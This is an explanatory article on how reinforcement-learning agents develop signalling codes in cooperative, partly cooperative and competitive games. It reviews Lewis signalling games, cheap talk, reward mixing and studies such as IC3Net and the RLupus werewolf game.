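# Cooperative and competitive training for emergent communication between AI agents

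## How agents learn to signal without a given language

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents learn from reward, over a channel whose symbols have no meaning when training starts. The agents have a task, a way of passing symbols to one another, and a score after each attempt, but no correct messages to copy. If a working code appears, it is because sending symbols and acting on them raised the score. A chatbot, by contrast, learns language from text that people have written.

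Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, reviewed 181 publications and dated the field's upsurge to 2016 to 2018, when researchers turned from hand-built simulations to agents that learn by reinforcement. They treat the level of cooperation between agents as a defining feature of any such experiment, and suggest that meaningful communication might emerge in a cooperative setting but not in a fully competitive one. The easiest case, where two agents gain from exactly the same outcomes, helps explain why.

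### Policies, rewards and trial and error

In this field, an agent is a program that takes in an observation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action for every observation. Neural agents store their policy in the weights of a network. After acting, the agent receives a number called the reward, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods for changing the policy to increase that reward. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes an update rule called REINFORCE, which increases the weight on actions that brought a positive reward and decreases it otherwise.

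Sending a symbol is an action like any other, so the procedure that teaches an agent to turn left can also teach it which symbol to send. Here, saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means that its training makes behaviour leading to that outcome more likely.

### The sender-receiver game

Language looks like something people must once have agreed on, yet agreeing seems to require a language. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea of "hitherto speechless elders" meeting to settle on the word for a cow (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, 2007). The philosopher David Lewis answered the puzzle in his book *Convention* (1969), arguing that a code can stay in place without any agreement so long as each side's habit makes the other side's habit worth keeping.

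*Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) describes the two roles in Lewis's model. The sender observes the state of the world but can only produce signs. The receiver sees only the signs and chooses an act that affects them both. The sender's rule maps states to signs, the receiver's rule maps signs to acts, and together the two rules form a protocol. In Lewis's example, the sexton of a Boston church sees how the British army is coming and hangs one lantern if it is coming by land or two if it is coming by sea. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and prepares the right defence.

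Lewis assumed that his agents were rational and had many beliefs about each other, which nobody can assume of an untrained neural network. Brian Skyrms dropped this requirement in 1996, showing that natural selection can produce the same codes in organisms with little or no psychology. Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain that his argument applies to any process that keeps successful behaviour and discards the rest, including trial-and-error learning.

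### Two states, two symbols

In the smallest version of the game, the world is in state A or state B, each with probability one half. The sender sees the state and sends x or y. The receiver sees the symbol but not the state, and answers A or B. Both agents earn 1 if the answer matches the state and 0 otherwise. Each agent has four possible deterministic rules, so a table can list the average reward for every pairing of rules.

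| Sender's rule | Receiver: x→A, y→B | Receiver: x→B, y→A | Receiver: always A | Receiver: always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→x, B→y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A→y, B→x | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a channel, the receiver can only guess, and both agents average 0.5. With one, two of the sixteen pairings of sender and receiver strategies earn 1, and they are the same code with the symbols swapped. The game favours neither, because x and y are equally good names for state A. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through this game in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* and concludes that two independent training runs will generally produce incompatible languages. If a sender from a run that settled on one code is paired with a receiver from a run that settled on the other, they earn 0, which is less than the 0.5 they would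 average by guessing.

A pairing is a Nash equilibrium when neither agent can earn more by changing its own rule while the other agent's rule stays the same. Both codes are equilibria, because no rule earns more than 1. So are the four pairings in the bottom right corner of the table, where the sender always sends the same symbol and the receiver always gives the same answer. The sender can't gain by changing its symbols if the receiver's answer never changes, and the receiver can't gain by changing its answers if it gets the same symbol in both states. The remaining pairings are not equilibria, because in each of them one agent could complete a code by changing only its own rule.

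Game theorists call an equilibrium "babbling" when messages carry no usable information and the receiver ignores them. The sender may repeat one symbol or choose symbols at random, regardless of the state. Garrido-Merchán stresses that a training run that ends with an unused channel has still converged, but to the wrong equilibrium, and that a better optimiser will not fix this.

Untrained agents start out babbling, and the urn model in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) illustrates how they learn to signal. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one x ball and one y ball. The receiver has one urn for each symbol, and each starts with one ball for each answer. Both agents choose by drawing a ball at random from the urn for the current state or symbol. They then return the balls they drew, and after a success each agent also adds another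 ball of the same kind to its urn.

Suppose the first success comes in state A, with the symbol x and the answer A. The sender's urn for state A now holds two x balls and one y ball, and the receiver's urn for x holds two A balls and one B ball. The average chance of success rises from 0.5 to 37/72, or about 0.514. This success also affects state B. The sender still picks x or y with equal probability there, but the receiver now answers correctly only a third of the time after x, compared with half the time after y. The next success in state B will therefore involve y with probability 0.6, and that success would make y more likely still. A single chance success has thus made the agents slightly more likely to associate x with A and y with B. Because each success rewards both agents, it shifts both their rules together. When a code has fully formed, each symbol carries one bit, exactly enough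 to distinguish two equally likely states.

In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues found that small groups of people can also quickly develop conventions for what signals mean in Lewis's game. They also tested versions in which theory predicts more difficulty, with more than two states or with some states more likely than others. Unequal odds can leave little to gain from signaling. If state A occurs 90% of the time, a receiver that ignores the signals and always answers A earns 0.9 on average, and a perfect code can add only 0.1.

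Neural agents play larger versions of the signalling game. In one described by Lazaridou and Baroni, a sender network sees two photographs of objects from about 500 categories, with one photograph marked as the target, and sends a single symbol. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and both agents earn a reward if it picks the target. With this reward as their only teaching signal, the agents developed effective codes, though not necessarily ones a person would recognise. In a later replication, agents trained on photographs could communicate about blobs of random noise nearly as well, so their symbols were very unlikely to be words for "dog" or "car". The reward favoured a code good enough for the task, and nothing pushed the agents towards a more human one.

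### Cheap talk and grounded channels

In the two-state game, the reward depends on the state and the answer, not on the symbol. Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Sending x doesn't reduce the sender's reward or commit the sender to anything, and the receiver cannot check x against the state before it answers.

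Cheap talk can still matter a great deal because the listener's response affects what everyone earns. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If both sides do better when the job matches her ability, Sally has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. She could even say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as Rayco knew what the words meant.

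Babbling is an equilibrium of the Sally game, as it is of every cheap-talk game, but Farrell and Rabin dismiss it there as absurd. They argue that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. This argument is persuasive for people, but untrained agents have no usual meaning to start from, so their escape from babbling depends on the kind of lucky reinforcement seen with the urns.

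In a grounded channel, by contrast, the rules of the game fix what messages mean. One way to do this is to make messages verifiable. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) contrasts cheap talk with models in which the messages the sender can use depend on the state. If the two-state game allowed the symbol x only in state A, then x would prove that the state was A, whatever the sender had learned. The rules can also make messages binding, like an offer in a negotiation that takes effect once the other side accepts. Results from a grounded channel provide little evidence about whether agents can create meaning from nothing.

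### How to tell that a code exists

In the two-state game, the table shows the protocol. With neural agents in a richer environment, researchers have to infer it from behaviour, and Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* how easily that inference goes wrong. They define positive signalling as a statistical dependence between an agent's messages and what it observes or does next. Positive listening means that at least one message changes the receiver's behaviour. If a sender follows a code but its receiver always answers A, there is positive signalling without positive listening.

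Lowe and colleagues trained two agents that learned to signal even though neither listened to the other. The agents exchanged symbols and then each chose an action, with rewards that overlapped only in part. Each round used a new random payoff table that both agents could see. The researchers measured signalling by the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which is zero when the two are unrelated. In the smallest games it was 0.202, compared with 0.001 for messages chosen at random, which suggests that the agents were signalling what they would do next.

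The researchers then replaced each symbol an agent sent with a random one, so that no message could influence its partner during or after training. The score was 0.198, indistinguishable from before. In direct tests on agents with an intact channel, changing the message also had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest.

This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. To choose actions well, those layers had to sort situations by the action each one called for, and the messages reflected that sorting as a by-product. Even an untrained message output scored 0.171. When Lowe and colleagues gave messages a separate network, the score fell to 0.028 in the smallest games. In the middle-sized games it fell from 0.510 to 0.124, so some of the effect remained.

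The agents also had little reason to listen. Both could see the payoffs, which predicted the partner's action about as well without the message as with it. In Lewis's game, by contrast, the sender knows something that the receiver can learn only from the sender.

Lowe and colleagues recommend testing whether a receiver listens by intervening on the message, which means changing it while holding everything else fixed and checking whether the receiver acts differently. They also accept it as sufficient evidence of communication if agents trained from scratch with a channel earn a higher reward than agents trained without one. A drop in reward when the channel is cut after training is weaker evidence, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages meant nothing. Lazaridou and Baroni add that the extra network capacity that comes with a channel may help agents learn even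 if the messages carry no information. If so, the comparison from scratch is also doubtful, and intervention is the safer test.

All the codes in the two-state game depend on the agents earning the same reward. Suppose the receiver still earns 1 for a match, but the sender earns 1 whenever the receiver answers A, regardless of the state. Farrell and Rabin give a similar example in which Sally, a worker, wants the demanding job even if her ability is low. A sender that had learned to send x only in state A would now earn more by sending x in state B as well. But x would then carry no information about the state, and the receiver would have no reason to keep acting on it.

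## What makes a setting cooperative, partly cooperative or competitive

If a sender earns 1 whenever the receiver answers A, the two agents' interests conflict only in state B, because in state A both do best if the receiver answers A. Researchers have used the word "competitive" for games like this one, for games in which the sender's and receiver's interests always conflict, and for games in which the sender and receiver are teammates facing another team. A claim that competition prevents communication could therefore be true of one kind of game and false of another.

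### Three relations between rewards

In a common-payoff game, such as Lewis's signalling game, each agent gets the same reward as the others in every outcome. *Multiagent Learning I*, a set of lecture slides, compares solving such a game to solving a problem with a single decision-maker: the task is to find the combination of policies that brings the highest reward. This approach doesn't work when rewards differ, because the best combination for one agent may be bad for another.

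Constant-sum games are at the opposite extreme. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2006), in *Game Theory intro*, define a game of pure competition as one in which two players' rewards add up to the same constant in every outcome (u₁ + u₂ = c), so one player can gain only if the other loses. A zero-sum game is the special case where c is 0. They add that there must be exactly two players, because three players can't all have completely opposed interests. If Ann and Bob each want the opposite of what Carol wants, then Ann and Bob want the same thing.

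Most games lie between these extremes. The agents' rewards differ, but their total varies between outcomes, so some outcomes can be better for both sides. These are the partly cooperative settings, which researchers usually call general-sum or mixed-motive games.

The units of reward are arbitrary, so adding up the players' rewards can mislead. The online essay *zero sum is a misnomer* uses the game of matching pennies, in which Alice scores 1 if two coins match and Bob scores 1 if they don't, so the scores always add up to 1. If Alice's scores were doubled, the total would be 2 when she won and 1 when Bob won, but neither player would have any reason to play differently. A useful first check is therefore whether both sides rank any two outcomes in the same order, which they never do in matching pennies.

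### Moving a game from one kind to another

Researchers can change the relation between agents without touching the rules of the game, by changing the reward that drives each agent's training. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, wrote this reward as

R = αR_A + βR_B

where R_A is the agent's own reward from the game and R_B is its partner's. A self-interested agent has α = 1 and β = 0. A "prosocial" agent has α = β = 1, which means that its training reward is the sum of the two. If both agents are prosocial, they have a shared reward.

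In this version of the two-state game, the sender earns 1 whenever the receiver answers A, and the receiver now earns 2 for an answer that matches the state. The table gives the sender's reward first and the receiver's second. The last column uses weights that Cao and colleagues did not try. The sender has α = 0 and β = −1, so its reward is the receiver's with the sign reversed, while the receiver stays self-interested.

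| State | Answer | Both self-interested | Both prosocial | Sender opposed to receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A | B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | A | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | B | 0, 2 | 2, 2 | −2, 2 |

With two self-interested agents, the total ranges from 0 to 3, and the game is partly cooperative. With two prosocial agents, it is a common-payoff game, and each agent averages 2.5 with a perfect code and 2 if the receiver always answers A. In the last column, every total is 0, so any gain for the receiver is an equal loss for the sender.

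Suppose the sender's α stays at 1 and its β rises from 0. In state B, the sender earns 1 if the receiver answers A and 2β if it answers B. Once β passes 0.5, the sender, like the receiver, does better when the answer is B. From then on, the two agents rank the answers in the same order in both states, so their interests agree, as they would with identical rewards, even though their rewards still differ.

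A shared reward also does not guarantee that communication is useful. If a match earned the receiver only 1, as in the original version of the example, the two rewards in state B would add up to 1 whichever answer the receiver gave. A receiver that always answered A would then do as well as one using a perfect code.

Cao and colleagues took the idea of mixing rewards from *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), which gives agent i the reward (1 − α)R_i + αR_j. At α = 0.5, this is half the sum of the two rewards, which creates the same incentives as the full sum. In a constant-sum game, R_j equals c − R_i, so the mixture becomes (1 − 2α)R_i + αc. Below α = 0.5, the agent's incentives don't change. At 0.5, its reward is the same in every outcome, so it has nothing to learn. Prosocial training can bring out common interests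 that a game already contains, but a constant-sum game has none.

Peysakhovich and Lerer studied a different obstacle to cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting and foraging. In their basic experiment, hunting together earned each player 2, foraging earned 1 whatever the other player did, and hunting alone earned less than foraging. Both players prefer hunting together, so they agree on the goal. But if hunting alone earns −2, a self-interested agent should hunt only if it thinks the chance that its partner will hunt is at least 3/4. For a prosocial agent, the threshold is 3/8. In the experiments, self-interested agents often ended up foraging, and making just one of the two agents prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial.

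If a self-interested pair of agents does worse than a prosocial pair, the cause may be a conflict of interest, but it may also be the risk that one agent tries to cooperate and the other doesn't.

### What agents can share besides a reward

Training can tie two agents together even when their rewards are opposed, most simply by running both on the same network weights. The agents can still behave differently because they receive different observations, but every update that improves one agent's behaviour also changes the other's. If the same weights write and read the messages, the sender can't stop using a code while the receiver continues to use it.

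The channel can also link the agents' interests. Neural networks learn by following gradients, which give the direction to change each weight to improve the result. If messages are continuous numbers, gradients can pass through them from the receiver into the sender. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that this turns several agents into one large network, with the channel as another layer. The receiver's errors then adjust the sender's weights in whatever direction helps the receiver. In the mixing formula, this has the effect of giving the sender a positive β, even though its official reward doesn't include one.

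Discrete symbols block gradients from the receiver to the sender, unless researchers replace the symbols with continuous approximations during training. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) avoided one such approximation, Gumbel-Softmax, partly because it would let the sender learn from gradients through the receiver's policy. They considered this an unfair advantage in a competitive game. They used REINFORCE to train the sender from its own reward alone.

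A third link is a centralised critic. A critic is a network that estimates expected reward and guides the training of a policy. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) describes a method called MADDPG in which each agent has its own critic, which takes all the agents' actions as input. This shares information during training, but the agents' interests stay separate as long as each critic estimates only its own agent's reward. A critic that estimated the total reward for all agents would credit each agent for the others' gains, in effect giving them a shared reward.

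### Rival teams: Task, Talk and Compete

*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, distinguishes cooperation within a team, cooperation between teams and competition between teams. Its examples of competition include *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which studies two rival teams. "Competition" here refers to the relationship between teams, so the agents that exchange messages may or may not be in conflict.

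Liang and colleagues started from Task & Talk, a question-and-answer game for two cooperating agents. One agent, A-bot, sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape. The other, Q-bot, has to name two of these attributes, but it can't see the object, and A-bot isn't told which two it needs. They exchange single symbols over several rounds, Q-bot choosing from three symbols and A-bot from four. Q-bot then guesses, and both agents receive +R if the guess is right and −10R if it is wrong.

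The new game, Task, Talk & Compete, has two such teams. Liang and colleagues linked the teams in three ways, separately and in combination:

- **Reward sharing**, which despite its name does not give the teams a shared reward. A team that guesses wrong loses 100R instead of 10R if the other team guesses right.
- **Dialog overhearing**, in which each team's agents receive the other team's messages during part of their training.
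- **Task sharing**, in which each team also receives information about the other team's object and task.

Training alternated between practice within each team and joint sessions. It stopped when the first team, called the "winning" team, reached 100% accuracy on the training objects. For the final test, the researchers replaced all input from the other team with zeros, so extra information at that stage could not explain a better score. They ran each condition ten times.

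The table shows average accuracy. The test on new objects measures how well the code generalised. For the two independent teams, which shared nothing, the first two columns give the results of the team that did better in validation.

| Condition | Winning team, training (%) | Winning team, test (%) | Losing team, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 88.5 | 45.6 | – |
| Two independent teams | 91.4 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
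| Task sharing | 94.4 | 53.1 | 41.7 |
| Overhearing | 96.8 | 65.7 | 23.1 |
| Overhearing and task sharing | 98.6 | 75.8 | 41.1 |
| Reward sharing | 99.5 | 68.5 | 43.8 |
| Reward and task sharing | 99.5 | 68.9 | 26.7 |
| Reward sharing and overhearing | 100.0 | 78.3 | 28.3 |
| All three | 98.8 | 77.2 | 28.9 |

Two other controls did little better than the single team. A harsher penalty for wrong answers gave a test accuracy of 49.7%, and roughly doubling the number of network parameters gave 53.3%. The winning teams also learned faster than the cooperative ones, especially early in training. Their messages were more closely related to the guesses that followed. The mutual information between A-bot's messages and Q-bot's guesses was 0.834 with all three links, compared with 0.675 for a single team and 0.719 for the better of two independent teams.

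Comparing the winners with a single team makes competition look more helpful than it is, however, because picking the winner of a pair raises the score even if the teams have no effect on each other. The best competitive result is still about 20 percentage points higher than that of the better of two independent teams. But when winners and losers are averaged together, the independent teams score 48% and the competitive conditions range from 44% to 58%. Much of the winners' advantage came with a worse result for the losers, whose training ended as soon as the winners finished.

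Liang and colleagues distinguish competition for resources, in which teams compete for a fixed amount and one team's gain is the other's loss, from competition for performance, in which the teams may both improve under pressure from each other. They studied competition for performance. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that the teams were not competing over the same reward and were in practice cooperating by helping each other start communicating.

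The payoffs largely support this objection. A team that guesses right earns +R whether the other team is right or wrong, so it gains nothing from its rival's failure, and both teams can get their best outcome at once. The phrase "helping each other" is harder to reconcile with the results, because the losing teams all did worse on the test than the single cooperative team. Liang and colleagues describe the loser as an auxiliary team that improves the winner's performance to its own detriment.

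Q-bot and A-bot shared a reward in every condition, so the study does not test communication between agents whose interests conflict. It is good evidence, however, that having a rival team can improve communication between teammates.

### Predators, prey and a gate for speaking

Singh and colleagues' system, IC3Net, looks more promising because its agents could send messages to rivals. It extends an earlier system called CommNet, in which each agent received the average of all the other agents' hidden states (the numbers a network carries from one step to the next). *When to Communicate* (2026) explains that CommNet is unsuitable for competitive settings because its agents always communicate with everyone, even when sharing information hurts them.

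Singh and colleagues gave each agent its own reward and a gate, a small network that decides at every step whether the agent speaks. A silent agent contributes nothing to the average the others receive. Agents use REINFORCE to learn when to speak, but the messages are continuous and learned through gradients, so a listener's reward can help shape what the speaker sends. Lying is also difficult because a speaker sends its own working memory, and a false message would disrupt the memory its next action depends on.

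The main test of the gate was a game in which several predators with limited vision search a grid for a prey that doesn't move. Each predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey. After that it earns 0.05 × n^λ per step, where n is the number of predators on the prey. The researchers changed λ to produce three versions of the game:

- In the cooperative version λ is 1, so three predators on the prey earn 0.15 each.
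- In the mixed version λ is 0, and they earn 0.05 each, however many there are.
- In the competitive version λ is −1, and they divide 0.05 between them, which gives each about 0.017.

The mixed version doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of game. Each predator is rewarded separately, but none gains or loses when another finds the prey. Singh and colleagues say that communicating neither helps nor hurts a predator in this case, and Noukhovitch and colleagues call it non-competitive and implicitly cooperative. Since the speaker has no reason to hide information, even a slight influence from the shared weights or the listener's gradients could be enough to make it communicate.

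In the competitive version with two predators, each loses 0.05 per step while neither has found the prey, and exchanging information can shorten the search. Once one arrives, it earns 0.05 per step while the other still loses 0.05. If the first sent a message that brought the other to the prey, each would earn 0.025. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe this as a fully cooperative stage followed by a fully competitive one. The second stage isn't strictly constant-sum, because the total reward per step rises from 0 to 0.05 when the second predator arrives. But the two predators still have opposing interests, which is what matters for whether the first has a reason to communicate.

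How often the predators opened their communication gates depended on the rewards. On a 5 × 5 grid, predators in the cooperative version sent messages almost all the time. In the competitive version they rarely did so, mostly before reaching the prey, and they stopped once they reached it. The prey in this experiment was also a learning agent. It could not move, but it could send messages, and it received a reward of 0.05 per step until a predator caught it. In every version, it learned not to send messages.

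Sharing weights with the predators slowed the prey in learning to follow its own reward but didn't stop it. In the cooperative version, the prey began by talking to the predators and took longer to fall silent, which Singh and colleagues attribute to all the other agents communicating. In the mixed version, the predators' training did not push as strongly towards speaking, and the prey easily learned to stay silent.

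Noukhovitch and colleagues dismiss the competitive result as "essentially non-communication". That is fair for the prey and for predators that have already arrived, but less fair for predators that are still searching, which sometimes send messages. However, an open gate shows only that an agent sent a message, and Singh and colleagues did not report testing whether the other predators in the competitive version used it.

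IC3Net's performance figures come from other settings. In the mixed version, with ten predators on a 20 × 20 grid, IC3Net took an average of 52.4 steps to finish, compared with 75.0 for agents with individual rewards and no channel. Agents with the gate permanently open took 50.2 steps, so communication helped, but the gate wasn't the reason. In 2026, *When to Communicate* still described IC3Net as working in cooperative, competitive and mixed settings, but for the competitive setting the experiments mainly show that agents can learn when to stop communicating.

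### Hidden teams: the werewolf game

In the party game Werewolf, a listener may not know whether a speaker is a friend or an enemy. A few werewolves hide among the villagers and know everyone's role, while each villager knows only its own. Each night the werewolves kill someone, and each day all the players vote on whom to execute. The villagers win if they execute the last werewolf, and lose if there are as many werewolves as villagers.

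*RLupus* (Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi, 2021) added a channel for signals with no given meaning. Its nine-player game had three werewolves, so each villager faced three enemies among the eight other players. The same symbol could come from a player that shared the villager's goal or from a werewolf trying to eliminate it. Learning to trust a signal could therefore be risky for a villager, and how risky would depend on how well the werewolves could imitate that signal.

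However, only the villagers learned. The werewolves followed fixed rules: they chose villagers at random, all targeted the same villager, or took revenge on villagers who had voted against them, so they could not work out what a signal meant or learn to fake one. Brandizzi and colleagues chose this because a second group of learners would have made the emergence of a language harder to study.

The villagers' rewards were mostly shared. The whole group gained 25 for a win and lost 25 for a defeat. Each agent also lost 1 per day and 5 if it died, and received a penalty for voting for a player who wasn't killed. A villager therefore had a small reason to prefer that someone else die.

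Signals greatly raised the villagers' win rate in most conditions. In nine-player games against random werewolves, villagers won 4.4% of the time without a channel, 19% when each player could send one binary signal and 45% when each could send nine. Purely random play would win about 3%. A single binary signal raised the win rate from 3% to 8% against werewolves that voted together, and from 12% to 40% against vengeful ones. In games with 21 players, nine binary signals raised it from 42% to 98%, but a single signal lowered it to 25%. Brandizzi and colleagues suspect that the agents with a single signal had explored the game badly.

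The agents in these comparisons learned with or without a channel from the start, so the results are reasonable evidence that the villagers were communicating, although the researchers did not analyse what the signals meant. The villagers were coordinating against opponents that, unlike human players of Werewolf, could not learn to deceive them. Brandizzi's later review nevertheless presents the study as a success in the face of strategic deception.

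### Comparisons that change the conflict itself

To find out how conflict affects communication, researchers have to vary how far the sender's and receiver's interests agree while keeping everything else as constant as possible. Liang and colleagues instead varied the links between two rival teams whose members always had the same interests, and Brandizzi and colleagues mainly varied the channel in the werewolf game.

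The three versions of the predator game change the relation between speaker and listener, but the predators share weights and communicate over a continuous channel, both of which can make them more cooperative than their rewards alone would. The results still show that agents speak less when speaking lowers their reward more, but they can't show how much agents with separate weights would speak.

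Cao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the rules of a negotiation game the same and changing the weights on the two agents' rewards from (1, 0) to (1, 1). This varies the conflict, but two settings are too few to show whether communication fades gradually or stops at some threshold. As in the Stag Hunt, moving to a shared reward may also remove the risk of cooperating alone.

Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the conflict between the agents in steps. In their game, the sender and receiver each have a target on a circle. The distance between the targets, called the bias, runs from 0°, where the rewards are identical, to 180°, where the game is constant-sum. Each agent has its own network and learns from its own reward, and in the main version the messages are discrete.

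## Why most studies give the agents a shared reward

The representative studies that open Lazaridou and Baroni's 2020 survey all gave the agents a shared reward. Most of the publications that Peters and colleagues reviewed in 2024 also used fully cooperative settings, and a few combined shared and individual rewards. Only one, by Noukhovitch and colleagues, had agents competing for rewards without a common goal, in a game where the sender's and receiver's interests diverge to varying degrees.

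*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) covers work with more practical aims and sorts 32 methods by the rewards researchers used with them. All 32 appear in the cooperative category. Five also appear as mixed, and one, IC3Net, as competitive. "Cooperative" is a little broader here than a single shared reward, because ten of the methods used only individual rewards, which researchers linked, for example, by making each agent's reward depend on how its teammates did.

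*The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, a newer review by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), also reports that cooperative settings dominate, but it gives no count and relies on many of the same examples. It cites Liang and colleagues' rival teams and Lowe and colleagues' payoff games as evidence that agents with partly shared rewards communicate selectively and strategically. Neither study is good evidence of that, because Liang and colleagues' agents sent messages to teammates with the same reward, and Lowe and colleagues' agents ignored the messages they received. Evidence about senders and receivers whose interests conflict is therefore even scarcer than the survey categories suggest.

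Some of the imbalance comes from how researchers define the subject. Brandizzi describes the field as learning to communicate to solve "collaborative tasks", which leaves little room for competing agents. *GlossoGen* (2026) describes Lewis's signalling games as two agents coordinating on a mutual goal. Few researchers have studied competition, so the counts are not evidence that it prevents communication.

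### What a shared reward makes easier

If the agents can earn more by communicating than by staying silent, a shared reward guarantees that at least one Nash equilibrium has a working code. Take the pair of rules, one for each agent, with the highest average reward. Neither agent can gain by changing its own rule, because the other would gain too and no pair earns more, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. It also earns more than silence, so its messages must carry information that the receiver uses.

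This argument fails when the rewards differ, as in the game where the sender earns 1 whenever the receiver answers A.

Shared rewards also help the agents learn. A cheap-talk message earns nothing by itself, so a sender can learn which messages are useful only from what the receiver does next. Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, expressed this in a formula. Their game has two equally likely states, 1 and 2, and two symbols, X and Y. The sender says X with probability p₁ in state 1 and p₂ in state 2. The receiver guesses state 1 with probability q_X after X and q_Y after Y. Both agents gain 1 for a correct guess and lose 1 for a wrong one, so their average reward is

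(p₁ − p₂)(q_X − q_Y)

The first bracket measures how much the sender's choice of symbol depends on the state, and the second measures how much the receiver's guess depends on the symbol. If the receiver is even slightly more likely to guess 1 after X, the second bracket is positive. The sender then earns more by saying X more often in state 1 and less often in state 2. That increases the first bracket, which gives the receiver more reason to guess 1 after X. If the sender's reward had the opposite sign, the sender would instead learn from the same slight tendency to say X less often in state 1, and the receiver would lose by continuing to favor 1 after X.

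A shared reward also makes success easier to measure. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) defines meaningful communication as communication that raises the expected reward above what agents earn without it. There is only one number to compare when the reward is shared, whereas with separate rewards the receiver's gain may be the sender's loss.

The comparison is most convincing in simple games. If a receiver can learn which of two pictures is the target only from the sender's messages, any success rate reliably above 50% must depend on those messages. In more complex environments, it is hard to tell whether agents improved because of their messages or their other actions, as the 2022 survey points out.

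Finally, most of the intended uses are team tasks. Chen and colleagues mention groups of robots and the control of electricity grids, where a designer wants all the agents to pursue one goal. StarCraft is a video game about warring armies, but according to the 2022 survey, most studies control only one of the armies, so the agents that learn to communicate are all on the same side.

### Two founding methods

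*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) gave agents fully cooperative tasks in which each agent could observe only part of the situation. One task came from a riddle about a hundred prisoners and a switch. The paper introduced two methods, which differ in how a sender learns whether its message was useful.

In reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL, each agent's network estimates how much reward will follow from each action and each symbol. The agent usually chooses the action and symbol with the highest estimates, but sometimes chooses at random to explore. It then adjusts its estimates based on the team's reward. The sender gets no other feedback, so if the receiver misreads a useful message, the sender learns to avoid sending that message.

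Differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL, gives the sender more detailed feedback during training:

1. The sender's network produces a real number instead of choosing a symbol.
2. A unit between the agents adds random noise to the number and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The receiver's network takes this as an input at the next step.
3. The receiver acts, and the training procedure calculates the error in its estimate of future reward.
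4. The procedure traces the error back through the receiver's network to see how each weight contributed to it. At the message input, it continues across the channel and into the sender's network, and adjusts the sender's weights as well.

After training, the unit sends 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise, so the agents exchange single bits. During training, the noise blurs numbers close to zero, so only clearly positive or negative numbers get through reliably. Foerster and colleagues found that the right amount of noise was essential for good performance.

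A RIAL sender learns how much reward followed the symbol it sent. A DIAL sender also learns in which direction to change its message, which reduces the need for trial and error. This correction comes from the receiver's error, so it helps the sender only if the two agents' interests align.

Foerster and colleagues reported that their methods could solve the benchmark tasks. According to *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019), simple versions of RIAL performed poorly, which led researchers to methods like DIAL. Shared rewards therefore became part of the training method as well as the task.

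In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), a sender helped a receiver pick one of two photographs, which came from a set covering 463 kinds of object. The agents shared no weights and learned with REINFORCE over 50,000 games.

The agents succeeded in every version of the game. Senders with a plain network reached 99% success with two symbols, even when they had 100 available. Two symbols can be enough because the receiver has only two pictures to choose from. These senders' symbols seemed to separate living from non-living things, though not cleanly. Senders whose network compared the two pictures feature by feature reached 100% success and used 10 to 58 symbols.

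The researchers then showed the sender and receiver different photographs of the same kinds of object, such as a Chihuahua for one and a Boston terrier for the other, so the agents could not rely on details of a particular picture. Success stayed between 92% and 100%, and the symbols matched human categories slightly better. Because the agents solved the game so reliably, researchers could study how human-like the codes were. Many later studies took up that question and kept the same reward.

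### Why a shared reward is not enough

Agents may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists, because babbling is an equilibrium too. In Lőrincz and colleagues' formula, the second bracket is zero if the receiver treats X and Y alike, so the sender has nothing to learn from. The receiver has nothing to learn from if the sender uses X and Y equally often in both states. Each agent can learn only if the other already gives X and Y different meanings, which is known as the joint exploration problem.

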